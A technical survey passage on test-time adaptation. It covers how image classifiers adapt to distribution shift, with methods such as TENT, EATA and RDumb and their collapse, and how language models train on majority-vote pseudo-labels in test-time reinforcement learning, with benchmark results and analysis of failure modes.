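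Recent methods build on such networks using the unlabelled test inputs. *Unsupervised Parameter Efficient Source-free Post-pretraining* (2025) takes a general image model and continues its self-supervised training on unlabelled test images. It uses low-rank adaptation, which trains a small number of added parameters instead of the whole network. This approach resembles Sagawa and colleagues' use of SwAV on the land-use task, but it starts from a stronger model and trains fewer parameters.

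Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Learning with Multiple Foundation Models for Source-Free Domain Adaptation*, adapt a smaller model to the test inputs while it also learns from two large general models trained on images and text, such as CLIP and BLIP. They argue that relying on only one general model biases the result towards whatever that model covers well. Using general models could help where ordinary self-training gets stuck, for example when a heavy stain makes the old classifier label everything as tumour, because the general models may make different mistakes. But they must be able to recognise the classes in question, which is very likely for cars and bicycles but much less certain for small clusters of tumour cells.

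Pre-training now provides some of the robustness to shift that adaptation was meant to provide, so the unadapted model is a harder baseline to beat. But pre-training hasn't removed the shift, as Grisi and colleagues show for pathology models. It also hasn't made adaptation reliable. In the comparisons that *PAS* summarises, no method was consistently better across benchmarks, and adapting could make a model worse.

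## Can a model adapt to a small batch, a stream or a single input?

The methods in the previous section train on thousands of test inputs or more before making their first prediction. A clinic that sends in one tray of slides can't supply that many, and may not have access to the old labelled slides. Test-time adaptation starts from a trained model and adapts it using whatever inputs arrive. Its methods range from replacing a few stored averages to retraining the whole network for every image.

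Most experiments use ImageNet-C, which applies 15 artificial corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, to 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes. Each corruption has five levels of severity.

### Recomputing normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which put each internal feature $z$ on a standard scale:

$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

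Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and the network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the offset $\beta$ during training. A trained network normally keeps the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ of the training data. If a new hospital's stain raises a feature's value in every patch, the stored mean is too low, and all later layers receive inputs on the wrong scale.

The simplest form of test-time adaptation recomputes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the test inputs and changes nothing else. A small batch gives noisy estimates, so Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, mix them with the training statistics:

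$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{tr} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{te}, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\sigma_{tr}^2 + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\sigma_{te}^2.$$

The batch has $n$ test inputs, and the training statistics count as much as $N$ more inputs. With $n = 4$ and $N = 16$, the training data get 80% of the weight. If a darkness feature averages 5 in training and 6.5 in the four test patches, the layer uses a mean of $0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 6.5 = 5.3$, which corrects only 0.3 of the 1.5 points the stain added. With 64 test patches, it would use 6.2 and correct 1.2 points.

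If the feature has variance $v$ and the stain moves its mean by $s$, the expected squared error of $\bar\mu$ is smallest at $N = v/s^2$, whatever the batch size. In the darkness example, $v$ is about 4.5, so the best $N$ is 2 for a stain that adds 1.5 points and 18 for one that adds 0.5. Choosing $N$ therefore requires guessing how large the shift is. Schneider and colleagues suggest values from 8 to 128 for batches of fewer than 32.

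On ImageNet-C, the new statistics raised the average accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, from 39.2% to 48.6% with batches of eight images, and to 50.7% with all 50,000. With $N = 16$, even a single image helped, because each feature takes values at many positions in the image. Without the training statistics, the network needed about eight images to do better than the unadapted model. Batches larger than 32 to 64 images added little. A network pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures gained nothing, which fits the pattern in the previous section.

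The method assumes that everything in the batch has shifted in the same way. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions together, adaptation barely reduced the error rate, from 61.1% to 60.9%. Like feature matching, the method also assumes that the mix of classes roughly matches the training data. Suppose the stain is unchanged, but a batch comes from a region that is entirely tumour. Its darkness scores centre on 7, so the layer subtracts 7 instead of 5. The old threshold now falls in the middle of the tumour scores, and the network classifies half of the tumour patches as healthy.

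Adapting the normalisation helps less on natural shifts than on corruptions. For ResNet-50, Schneider and colleagues report a gain of 3.9 points on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of familiar objects, and 2.2 points on ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles. They found no gain on a new set of ordinary photographs, where there was no systematic shift to correct. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that ResNet-50 gets almost entirely wrong, the error rate stayed above 99%. A laboratory's stain is more like a corruption than like the shifts in these collections, because every slide goes through the same process. Schneider and colleagues mention earlier work in which adapting the normalisation removed differences between sets of tissue images.

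### Labelling a batch together

Another approach leaves the whole network alone and adjusts its predictions. LAME, which Boudiaf and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for labels that stay close to the network's predictions but agree for inputs with similar features. It repeats the update

$$q_i(y) \propto p_i(y)\,\exp\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,q_j(y)\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the network's prediction for input $i$, $q_i$ is the adjusted one, and $w_{ij}$ measures how similar inputs $i$ and $j$ are. Suppose the network gives a patch a 45% chance of being tumour, and its two closest neighbours, each with weight 0.5, have a 95% chance. The first update multiplies the patch's odds by $e^{0.95 - 0.05} \approx 2.5$ and raises its chance to 67%.

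LAME is a form of transductive learning that labels the inputs in a batch together, using the cluster assumption that nearby inputs tend to share a class. It suits batches that contain many inputs of the same class, such as neighbouring patches from one slide. In a random batch of 64 images from 1,000 classes, an image has a 6% chance of sharing its class with any other, so its nearest neighbours almost always belong to other classes. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, tested LAME on such batches of severely corrupted images, and average accuracy fell from 18.2% to 17.4%. They point out that LAME was designed for streams in which successive inputs are related. Each label also depends on the rest of the batch, which a malicious sender could exploit.

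Image-text models such as CLIP base their first predictions on text. CLIP turns an image and a list of class names into feature vectors and chooses the name whose vector is closest to the image's. Adaptation methods can then use the test images to estimate where the images of each class lie in feature space. A transductive method labels a whole batch jointly, using both the text and the images, while other methods collect the same information one image at a time.

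*Efficient Test-time Adaptation through Candidate Verification and Divergence Shifts* (Oh, Kang and Ryu, 2026) describes a method that works one image at a time. It stores up to 16 feature vectors for each class, taken from earlier test images that the model labelled confidently. For a new image, it takes CLIP's three most likely labels as candidates. For each of these classes, it measures how well a combination of the stored vectors reproduces the new image, and how much adding the image would change the class's relation to the other two. It chooses the label that fits best and causes the least change.

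Across 11 data sets of natural images, including flowers, aircraft and satellite pictures, this raised the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 version of CLIP from 56.6% to 64.0%, with gains on all 11. Other methods in the same comparison were less dependable. On the satellite pictures, a larger CLIP model was 47.0% accurate without adaptation, 64.5% with the best method in the published comparison and 34.3% with the worst. O-TPT, a recent method, had a slightly lower average over the 11 data sets than no adaptation. Oh and colleagues shuffled the test images in every run, so these figures don't cover a stream in which the same class keeps arriving.

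### Entropy minimisation with TENT

TENT changes the network itself, but only slightly. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, process each batch in four steps:

1. Recompute $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the batch.
2. Predict a label for every input.
3. Calculate the average entropy of the predictions, and change every $\gamma$ and $\beta$ a little in the direction that lowers it.
4. Keep the new values for the next batch.

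The scales and offsets make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. Wang and colleagues justify the loss by showing that on corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy are more often right.

On ImageNet-C, TENT had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputing statistics alone. For a digit classifier trained on photographed house numbers and tested on handwritten digits, TENT reduced the error from 18.2% to 10.0%. But when the classifier was trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers, TENT raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. The unadapted model was wrong about most of the house numbers, so making it more confident mainly strengthened its mistakes. A method that trained on labelled handwriting and unlabelled house numbers together reduced the error to 38.7%.

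TENT also needs more test inputs than recomputing the statistics does. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, varied the number of test images under severe noise. The unadapted model was 2.2% accurate, and recomputing the statistics alone raised accuracy to 15.5% on the full test set. TENT reached about the same accuracy, 14% to 18%, with between 256 and 2,048 images. It reached 20.9% with 10,000 images and 28.4% with all 50,000.

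### Why predictions can collapse to one class

A model that gives every input the same label with complete certainty has zero entropy, so nothing in TENT's loss rules this solution out. With two classes, let $s$ be the score in favour of tumour and $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ the predicted probability. Then

$$\frac{dH}{ds} = -s\,p\,(1-p),$$

and lowering the entropy pushes positive scores up and negative scores down. All inputs share the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$, however, so their pushes partly cancel.

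Suppose the update can change only an offset added to every score, and that six patches in a batch score 1 and two score −1. Each patch pushes the offset towards the sign of its own score with a strength of about 0.20, so the average push is 0.10 towards tumour. When the offset reaches 0.5, the six patches push harder and the other two push less, so the average rises to 0.14. Once the offset passes 1, all eight scores are positive, and further updates only make the model more certain that every patch is tumour.

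Evenly mixed batches keep such pushes close to balance. Several common conditions upset it:

- **Tiny batches.** A single input meets no opposition from other inputs. With a batch size of one, Niu and colleagues found that TENT's accuracy under severe noise fell to 0.1%, which is what guessing among 1,000 classes would achieve. Recomputing over a sliding window of the last 64 images brought it to 29.5%.
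- **Inputs sorted by class.** Batch after batch pushes in the same direction. The new statistics have also moved many of the inputs across the boundary, as in the all-tumour batch, and the entropy step then makes those errors more confident.
- **Mixed shifts.** One set of statistics and offsets has to serve inputs that need different corrections. When Niu and colleagues mixed all 15 corruptions at the highest severity, TENT lowered accuracy from 18.0% to 2.3%. At medium severity it still helped slightly, from 39.8% to 41.5%.
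- **Long streams.** Small imbalances have more time to add up.

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) studied long streams, with 7.5 million images per run. Within each run, the corruption changed gradually, for example from fog to rain, but the difficulty for an unadapted ResNet-50 was kept constant. The table gives average accuracy in per cent at three levels of difficulty. The other methods in the table are remedies for collapse.

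| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New statistics alone | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| TENT | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA (EATA without its weight penalty) | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

A method that only recomputes the normalisation statistics can't collapse in this way, because it carries nothing over from one batch to the next. Press and colleagues also tested TENT on a toy network with one normalisation layer and one linear layer. Its accuracy rose at first, then either stayed high or collapsed, depending on the noise in the data, so an early rise may not last. The parameters grew steadily in both the toy network and a real one, but in the real one they grew sharply only after accuracy had collapsed, which is too late to be a useful warning.

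### Filters, penalties and averaged weights

Niu and colleagues' EATA method tries to prevent collapse by learning from fewer inputs. It ignores inputs whose entropy $E$ is above a threshold $E_0$ and weights the rest by $e^{E_0 - E}$, so the most confident predictions count most. For 1,000 classes, the threshold is 2.76 and the maximum entropy is 6.91. A second filter drops inputs whose predictions are too similar to the running average of earlier ones. This saves computation and stops a long run of one class from dominating the updates. Under severe noise, the entropy filter raised accuracy from 28.4% to 34.3%, and adding the second filter raised it to 35.0%.

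EATA also penalises changes to parameters that mattered for the original task. It adds to the loss

$$\lambda \sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{0})^2,$$

where $\theta_i^0$ is a parameter's original value and $\omega_i$ measures how sensitive the original model's loss is to it. Estimating $\omega_i$ takes unlabelled inputs that resemble the training data. Niu and colleagues used 2,000 and found that a few hundred were enough, but this is still more access than TENT requires. In return, EATA stayed almost as accurate on clean photographs as before adaptation, while TENT without resets fell towards zero on both clean and corrupted photographs after the first three corruptions.

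The filters depend on the model's own confidence, so confident mistakes pass through and get the most weight. The penalty also doesn't prevent a loss of accuracy in every network. Press and colleagues found that on the medium stream, EATA lowered the accuracy of a vision transformer, a different type of network, from 42.0% to 38.5%.

SAR combines EATA's entropy filter with a search for parameters at which the entropy would stay low even after a small change $\epsilon$:

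$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} H(\theta + \epsilon).$$

Liang and colleagues describe this as keeping the model in a flat area of the loss. This is meant to limit the damage from a misleading batch. SAR also restores the original model if the entropy drops so far that a collapse is likely. It was built for small and unbalanced batches. On ordinary shuffled batches, Sreeram and colleagues measured 44.1% accuracy for SAR, compared with 42.9% for TENT and 48.4% for ETA, so its protection may reduce accuracy somewhat when conditions are easy.

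CoTTA keeps a second copy of the network, the teacher, whose weights are a moving average of the adapting network's recent weights. The teacher supplies pseudo-labels, which CoTTA can average over several altered copies of an image, and the adapting network learns to reproduce them. Averaging the weights slows drift but doesn't stop it, because the teacher drifts along with the adapting network. CoTTA also resets a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step. On a stream of 750,000 images, it reached 34.0% accuracy, compared with 18.0% for the unadapted model. In tests on streams ten times as long, its accuracy ended up well below the unadapted model's.

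Another option is to reward a model for spreading its predictions over all the classes, which discourages it from predicting the same class for every input. This assumes that the classes are about equally common, so at a hospital where only 20% of patches are tumour, it would push the model to label too many patches as tumour. In tests by Press and colleagues, one such method had an average accuracy of 22.2% on the easy streams, with a standard deviation of 18.4 points between runs.

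### What resetting alone achieves

Press and colleagues propose RDumb, which runs ETA and restores the original parameters after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. It does nothing else to prevent collapse. On the medium streams, the resets raised ETA's accuracy from 1.1% to 38.9%, higher than that of any of the more elaborate methods.

Resetting works because ETA learns quickly and deteriorates slowly. On a new corruption, it reached its best accuracy after about 200 batches, so with a reset every 1,000 batches it spends only about a fifth of each interval relearning. Accuracy on held-out corruptions was 46.7% with that interval, 46.4% with resets every 2,000 batches and 42.1% with resets every 125.

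In the experiments of Niu and colleagues, resetting TENT after every batch made it less accurate than using new statistics alone. TENT's advantage comes from carrying small improvements from batch to batch, which also lets errors accumulate. Periodic resets limit how long errors can build up, but the model can still fail between them. An interval of 1,000 batches suited shuffled photographs, but a model might collapse much sooner on a stream sorted by class. Even on shuffled streams, one of the nine networks that Press and colleagues tested did slightly worse with RDumb than without adaptation on the hardest level.

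Research on continual adaptation has mostly tried to do without resets. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem as adapting to a series of unknown shifts without resetting the model. The two main dangers it names are losing what the model learned in its original training and accumulating errors from wrong pseudo-labels. A reset deals with both but also discards whatever the model has learned about the test data. The survey considers only covariate shift, so it doesn't cover hospitals where the share of tumour patches changes along with the stain.

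### Adapting to a single input

A single patch reveals little about the stain, because it may be dark from heavy staining or from a tumour. There are also no other inputs to balance entropy minimisation. Methods for single inputs therefore create a task from the input itself.

MEMO makes a set of altered copies $A_1(x), \dots, A_B(x)$ of the image and minimises the entropy of the average prediction,

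$$H\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} p\big(\cdot \mid A_b(x), \theta\big)\right).$$

MEMO's loss is the entropy of the average prediction across altered copies of the input, so it is low only when the copies receive the same label with confidence. If the network assigns probability 1 to tumour for half of the copies and to healthy tissue for the other half, the average entropy of the predictions is 0, but the entropy of the average prediction is 0.69. MEMO restores the original parameters after each prediction, so errors can't accumulate. It still relies on alterations that leave the true label unchanged, and on the network labelling most copies correctly before it adapts.

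Test-time training uses a side task that needs no labels, usually recognising whether an image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The network has shared layers followed by one output for the real labels and another for the side task, and it learns both tasks on the training data. When a test image arrives, the method rotates it, updates the network to recognise the rotations, and then predicts the label. Such methods update only the shared layers at test time, while TENT can in principle adjust any parameter (Xiao and Snoek, 2024, *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*).

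Let $g_{side}$ and $g_{main}$ be the gradients of the two losses with respect to the shared layers. A small step of size $\eta$ on the side task changes the main loss by about

$$-\eta\; g_{side} \cdot g_{main}.$$

A gradient step on the side task helps if its gradient points in broadly the same direction as the main task's gradient, $g_{main}$, but $g_{main}$ depends on the missing label, so there is no way to check this at test time. Predicting rotation is a plausible side task for photographs of animals and cars, which have a right way up. Tissue patches don't, so a pathology model would need another side task. The method also requires control over the original training, which a hospital that receives a finished model doesn't have.

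Niu and colleagues compared these methods on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. The table averages their results over the 15 corruptions.

| Method | Test inputs that can affect a prediction | Accuracy (%) | Training passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | The image itself | 18.0 | 0 |
| Averaging over altered copies, no training | The image itself | 17.7 | 0 |
| MEMO | The image itself | 23.9 | 64 |
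| New statistics alone | The current batch | 33.5 | 0 |
| TENT, reset after every batch | The current batch | 30.6 | 1 |
| TENT | The current and earlier batches | 42.6 | 1 |
| EATA | The current and earlier batches | 47.8 | 0.5 |
| Test-time training | The image and all earlier ones | 37.6 | 20 |

Test-time training used a different network, which was 17.4% accurate before adaptation. Most of its gain probably comes from keeping its updates from one image to the next in the stream. On CIFAR-10-C, a similar benchmark with ten classes, it reduced the error from 22.8% to 15.6% when it kept its updates, but only to 21.5% when it reset the network for every image. MEMO reduced the error of a comparable network from 22.5% to 19.6%, and simply averaging predictions over altered copies of each image did nearly as well, at 19.9%.

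The gap between methods was much smaller on the natural shift of ImageNet-R, where the unadapted model had an error rate of 63.8%. MEMO reduced it to 58.8%, new statistics to 59.7%, TENT to 57.7% and EATA to about 55%. A batch helps less there, presumably because paintings and cartoons don't share one simple distortion.

### Where adaptation does harm

Averages over many corruptions can hide cases in which the unadapted model did better. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) looked for such cases in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, a small study of one network on CIFAR-10-C. They tested each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity separately, with 10,000 images in batches of 200.

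| | Unadapted | New statistics | TENT | Their version of EATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain (percentage points) | – | 12.2 | 13.3 | 12.3 |
| Accuracy at the lowest severity (%) | 86.9 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 90.4 |
| Accuracy at the highest severity (%) | 56.5 | 79.6 | 81.4 | 79.7 |
| Combinations in which it did harm | – | 7 | 6 | 7 |

Nearly all of TENT's gain came from the new statistics. Guha Majumdar and Saha say the ranking of the three methods is uncertain because their confidence intervals overlap. That seems too cautious, since the methods were tested on the same 75 combinations and TENT had the highest average at every severity.

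The harm occurred under mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast and focus, where the unadapted model was already at least 90% accurate. Statistics from 200 images are noisier than those from the whole training set, and these shifts were too small for correcting them to make up for the noise. The losses were small, however. TENT lost 1.1 points under the mildest change in brightness and gained 39.9 under the most severe impulse noise. For a hospital that doesn't know how large its shift is, adapting looks worthwhile, provided that its batches are as large and as well mixed as these.

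Their EATA scored on average within 0.1 points of the new statistics, which they attribute to its filters leaving too few images to learn from. The settings probably explain this. They dropped any image whose prediction had a cosine similarity above 0.05 to the running average of predictions. Niu and colleagues chose that threshold for 1,000 classes and used 0.4 for ten. If the average is spread evenly over ten classes, every prediction has a similarity of at least $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$, so a threshold of 0.05 would discard almost everything after the first batch. The result therefore isn't good evidence against EATA, but it shows how badly settings can transfer from one problem to another. A user without labels would have had no accuracy figures to reveal the mistake.

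Guha Majumdar and Saha also ran a stream of 256 batches without resets and saw no collapse. Press and colleagues used streams of about 117,000 batches, so the shorter run is weak evidence that a model would avoid collapse over months of use.

### The time that adaptation takes

In these experiments, the next batch arrives only after the model has finished adapting. Sreeram and colleagues measured the delay for nine methods with ResNet-50 on a desktop graphics card. A batch of 64 images took 39 milliseconds without adaptation, 41 with new statistics, 97 with TENT and 195 with SAR. Most of the extra time comes after the prediction, when the next batch has to wait while the method calculates gradients.

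When a new batch arrived every 40 milliseconds, TENT could process only 41% of the batches. With every missed image counted as an error, TENT labelled 16.6% of all images correctly, compared with 18.2% for the unadapted model and 30.8% for a model with only its statistics updated. When batches arrived a quarter as often, the ranking of the methods was almost the same as without a time limit. Across 240 combinations of corruptions and time limits, the method that was usually best with unlimited time came first in only 29.

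Stopping adaptation partway through was also risky. Sreeram and colleagues allowed each method one second of extra computing time, then froze the model. Most gradient-based methods used up this time after about 20 batches, and their accuracy then fell to 0.1%. They had discarded the training statistics, and 20 batches were too few to provide reliable replacements for the frozen model. A method that kept the training statistics remained at 32.2%.

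These limits matter more for a camera on a vehicle than for a pathology laboratory. At the measured speeds, processing the 10,000 patches of one slide would take about 15 seconds with TENT and 6 seconds without it.

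## Can language models learn from unanswered test questions?

Exam questions given to a language model often come without an answer key, so they are unlabelled test data. The model can write many different solutions to the same question, and if most of them end in the same answer, that answer may well be right. It can then be used as a pseudo-label, which the image classifiers above had no similar way to produce.

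### Training on a majority vote

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned this into a training method called test-time reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning for mathematics samples solutions from a model, rewards those that reach the known answer, and makes them more probable. TTRL replaces the known answer with a vote:

1. Sample 64 solutions to a question from the current model.
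2. Extract the final answer from each one, and take the most frequent answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Keep 32 of the solutions. Give each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.
4. Update the model so that solutions with an above-average reward become more probable and the rest less probable.
5. Continue through the questions, then start again, with new votes from the updated model.

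Zuo and colleagues made 80 passes through AIME 2024 (30 questions from a hard American school competition), 30 through AMC (83 easier competition questions) and 10 through MATH-500 (500 problems of mixed difficulty).

For step 4 they mainly used GRPO, a standard algorithm that compares each solution with the others for the same question. If a share $q$ of the solutions match the pseudo-label, the update weights are

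$$+\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}} \ \text{ for a match}, \qquad -\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}} \ \text{ for any other solution}.$$

When 60% match, these are about 0.82 and −1.22. When all match, every solution has the average reward, so the question has no further effect.

The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after TTRL, with separate training for each benchmark. GPQA-Diamond consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

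| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
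| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains in mathematics are large, but each AIME question is worth 3.3 points, so Llama's gain on AIME is less than two questions. The gains on GPQA-Diamond are small. Five of the six models started at 25% to 33%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so their votes probably contained little information.

Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the true answers. The resulting accuracy curve was close to TTRL's, which suggests that wrong pseudo-labels lowered accuracy only slightly on that benchmark.

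A user could also take the vote and skip the training. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both approaches with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. A vote among 16 solutions was right on 19.2% of AIME questions, 49.4% of AMC questions and 65.0% of MATH-500 questions. A single solution after TTRL was right on 15.8%, 48.9% and 73.0%. For this model, voting alone provides most of the benefit, and TTRL's main advantage is that answering takes fewer tokens, about 1,600 for one solution compared with about 61,000 for the vote.

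Zuo and colleagues report a better result from their AMC run with the same model. After training, a single solution was over 20 points more accurate than a vote among 16 solutions had been before training. This is hard to reconcile with Liao's figures, unless the two groups' sampling methods explain the difference.

### Other questions

In these experiments, the model trains on the same questions it is scored on, which is called transductive learning. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model has learned a rule that works on other questions, because repeated training on 30 questions could simply make it settle on one answer to each.

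Liao and colleagues tested this by adapting Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one benchmark and measuring its accuracy on all three.

| TTRL training on | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unadapted) | 7.7 | 28.6 | 32.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 42.9 | 65.5 |
| AMC | 11.5 | 48.9 | 66.6 |
| MATH-500 | 10.8 | 43.2 | 73.0 |

Training on the 30 AIME questions produced about four fifths of the MATH-500 gain that training on MATH-500 itself produced, so most of that gain must be general. Training on MATH-500 produced only about two fifths of the AIME gain that training on AIME produced, but this comparison rests on a difference of one or two questions.

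All three benchmarks contain competition mathematics, so this is transfer to similar questions. Training on half of one benchmark and comparing scores on the two halves would be a stricter test of how much TTRL gains from seeing the scored questions.

### Two reasons for a wrong majority

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyse when the majority vote is wrong. They consider a question with two possible answers, which a model answers correctly with probability $\rho$ on each attempt. The answer it gives more than half the time is therefore right if $\rho > \tfrac12$ and wrong if $\rho < \tfrac12$.

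A vote among $m$ independent samples can miss the usual answer by bad luck. The probability of this is at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-2m\big(\rho - \tfrac12\big)^2\Big),$$

which shrinks quickly as $m$ grows. If the usual answer is right, this also limits the probability of a wrong pseudo-label. If the usual answer is wrong, the pseudo-label can be right only when the vote misses it, so more samples make things worse.

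When $m = 101$ and $\rho$ is 0.6 or 0.4, the exponent is $-2 \times 101 \times 0.01 = -2.02$, and the bound is 0.133.

| | $\rho = 0.6$ | $\rho = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a single answer is wrong | 40% | 60% |
| Chance that a vote among 101 is wrong, from the bound | at most 13.3% | at least 86.7% |
| The same chance, calculated directly | about 2% | about 98% |

Suppose 70% of a test's questions are of the first kind and 30% are of the second. A single answer is wrong 46% of the time, and a vote among 101 answers is wrong 31% of the time. Taking more samples cannot bring the error rate below 30%.

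The same division appears in a bound on the trained model. Wang and colleagues study a version of the training that uses pairs of solutions, one with the majority answer and one without, and increases the probability of the first relative to the second. With high probability,

$$\text{true loss} \le \text{loss on the pseudo-labels} + \alpha + e^{-2m\gamma^2} + \text{a term that shrinks with more pairs}.$$

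Here $\alpha$ is the share of questions on which the usual answer is wrong, and $\gamma$ is the smallest distance between $\rho$ and $\tfrac12$ across all questions. The user can reduce the last two terms by sampling more solutions and collecting more questions, but neither reduces $\alpha$.

The user also cannot tell from the samples which questions belong to $\alpha$. A typical vote is 61 to 40 for the right answer when $\rho = 0.6$ and for the wrong answer when $\rho = 0.4$, so the user sees the same split in both cases. Even a large majority shows only that another vote would probably have the same result. As with the two worlds earlier, the user needs evidence or assumptions from outside the sample to tell the cases apart.

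The threshold of one half applies when there are only two answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the right answer can win with a small share of the votes if the wrong votes are spread over many answers. On AIME 2024, the most frequent answer from the unadapted Qwen2.5-Math-7B made up only 16.6% of its answers on average.

### Learning from wrong votes

In that experiment, the initial vote was right on only 37% of the questions, yet accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Zuo and colleagues attribute the gain to what they call a "lucky hit". A wrong solution should receive a reward of 0, and it still does when the pseudo-label is also wrong, as long as the two answers differ. Counted this way, 92% of the initial rewards were correct.

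This number is less reassuring than it sounds, because most rewards can be correct even when training reinforces a wrong answer. Suppose that of 64 solutions, 11 reach the same wrong answer, 5 reach the right one and 48 reach various other wrong answers. The rewards are correct for those 48, or 75% of the total, but all the positive rewards go to the 11 wrong solutions that agree. The GRPO formula above gives each of these a weight of about 2.2 and each of the other solutions, including the 5 right ones, a weight of −0.46. Training on this question therefore makes the most common wrong answer more likely. The overall gain must come from the questions on which the vote was right and from whatever carries over between questions.

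Lucky hits also depend on wrong answers varying. Multiple-choice questions with four options allow only three wrong answers, which may be another reason the gains on GPQA-Diamond are small.

### Failures in practice

Liao and colleagues found that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder questions. Their accuracy figures imply that the majority vote among 16 solutions was wrong on 35% of MATH-500 questions, 51% of AMC questions and 81% of AIME questions. TTRL is therefore least reliable on the hardest questions, where a user would most want help.

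Zuo and colleagues saw a related pattern when they divided MATH-500 into its five difficulty levels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each separately. The gain fell from 45 points on the easiest level to 17 on the hardest.

Wang and colleagues ran TTRL with five other models on six benchmarks and reported accuracy after a fixed amount of training, not the best accuracy reached during it. TTRL beat the unadapted model in 23 of the 30 combinations. In four it finished lower, and in three the training collapsed. Five of these seven failures occurred on GPQA-Diamond and on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. The largest measured drop was from 39.5% to 10.9%, for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the MMLU-Pro questions. A method that rewards low entropy instead of agreement collapsed in 11 combinations, as could be expected from the experience with image models.

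An average can also rise while the model loses answers it used to get right. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual questions from AIME 2025 and MATH-500 during training, using three models. They found that 44.5% of the questions were reliably solvable from the start and stayed so. The models lost accuracy on 21.6% and learned to solve only 0.7% that had been out of reach. (The rest fell into intermediate groups or stayed wrong.)

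The losses depended heavily on the model. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on more than half of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 13.8% and Qwen3-4B on 0.8%. On the questions Llama ended up getting wrong, the right answer received about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none by the last third. Once a wrong answer led the vote, the right one rarely regained the lead.

Llama seems to have lost some right answers, because the loss also appears in the votes, but the size of the loss is uncertain. Lin and colleagues report that Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. They also report an average loss of 63 points on the questions that got worse, and an average gain only in the "learned" group, which contained 0.2% of the questions. If both sets of figures described the same change, overall accuracy would have fallen by at least 30 points. The researchers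 may have measured accuracy on individual questions under different conditions from the benchmark score.

### Remedies and the access they need

Wang's analysis suggests sorting the proposed remedies by whether they use information from outside the model. Remedies that use only the model's own samples can deal with majority votes that come out wrong by chance. When the majority is consistently wrong, they can slow the damage, but correcting the answer requires outside information.

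Wang and colleagues propose a method of the first kind. It updates the model more cautiously on questions where the vote was split, and it stores solutions to questions on which the model's answers once all agreed, so that later votes don't overwrite them. The method matched or beat the best of three competing methods in 24 of the 30 combinations. It can't help when the model is consistently wrong, because the vote then looks reliable.

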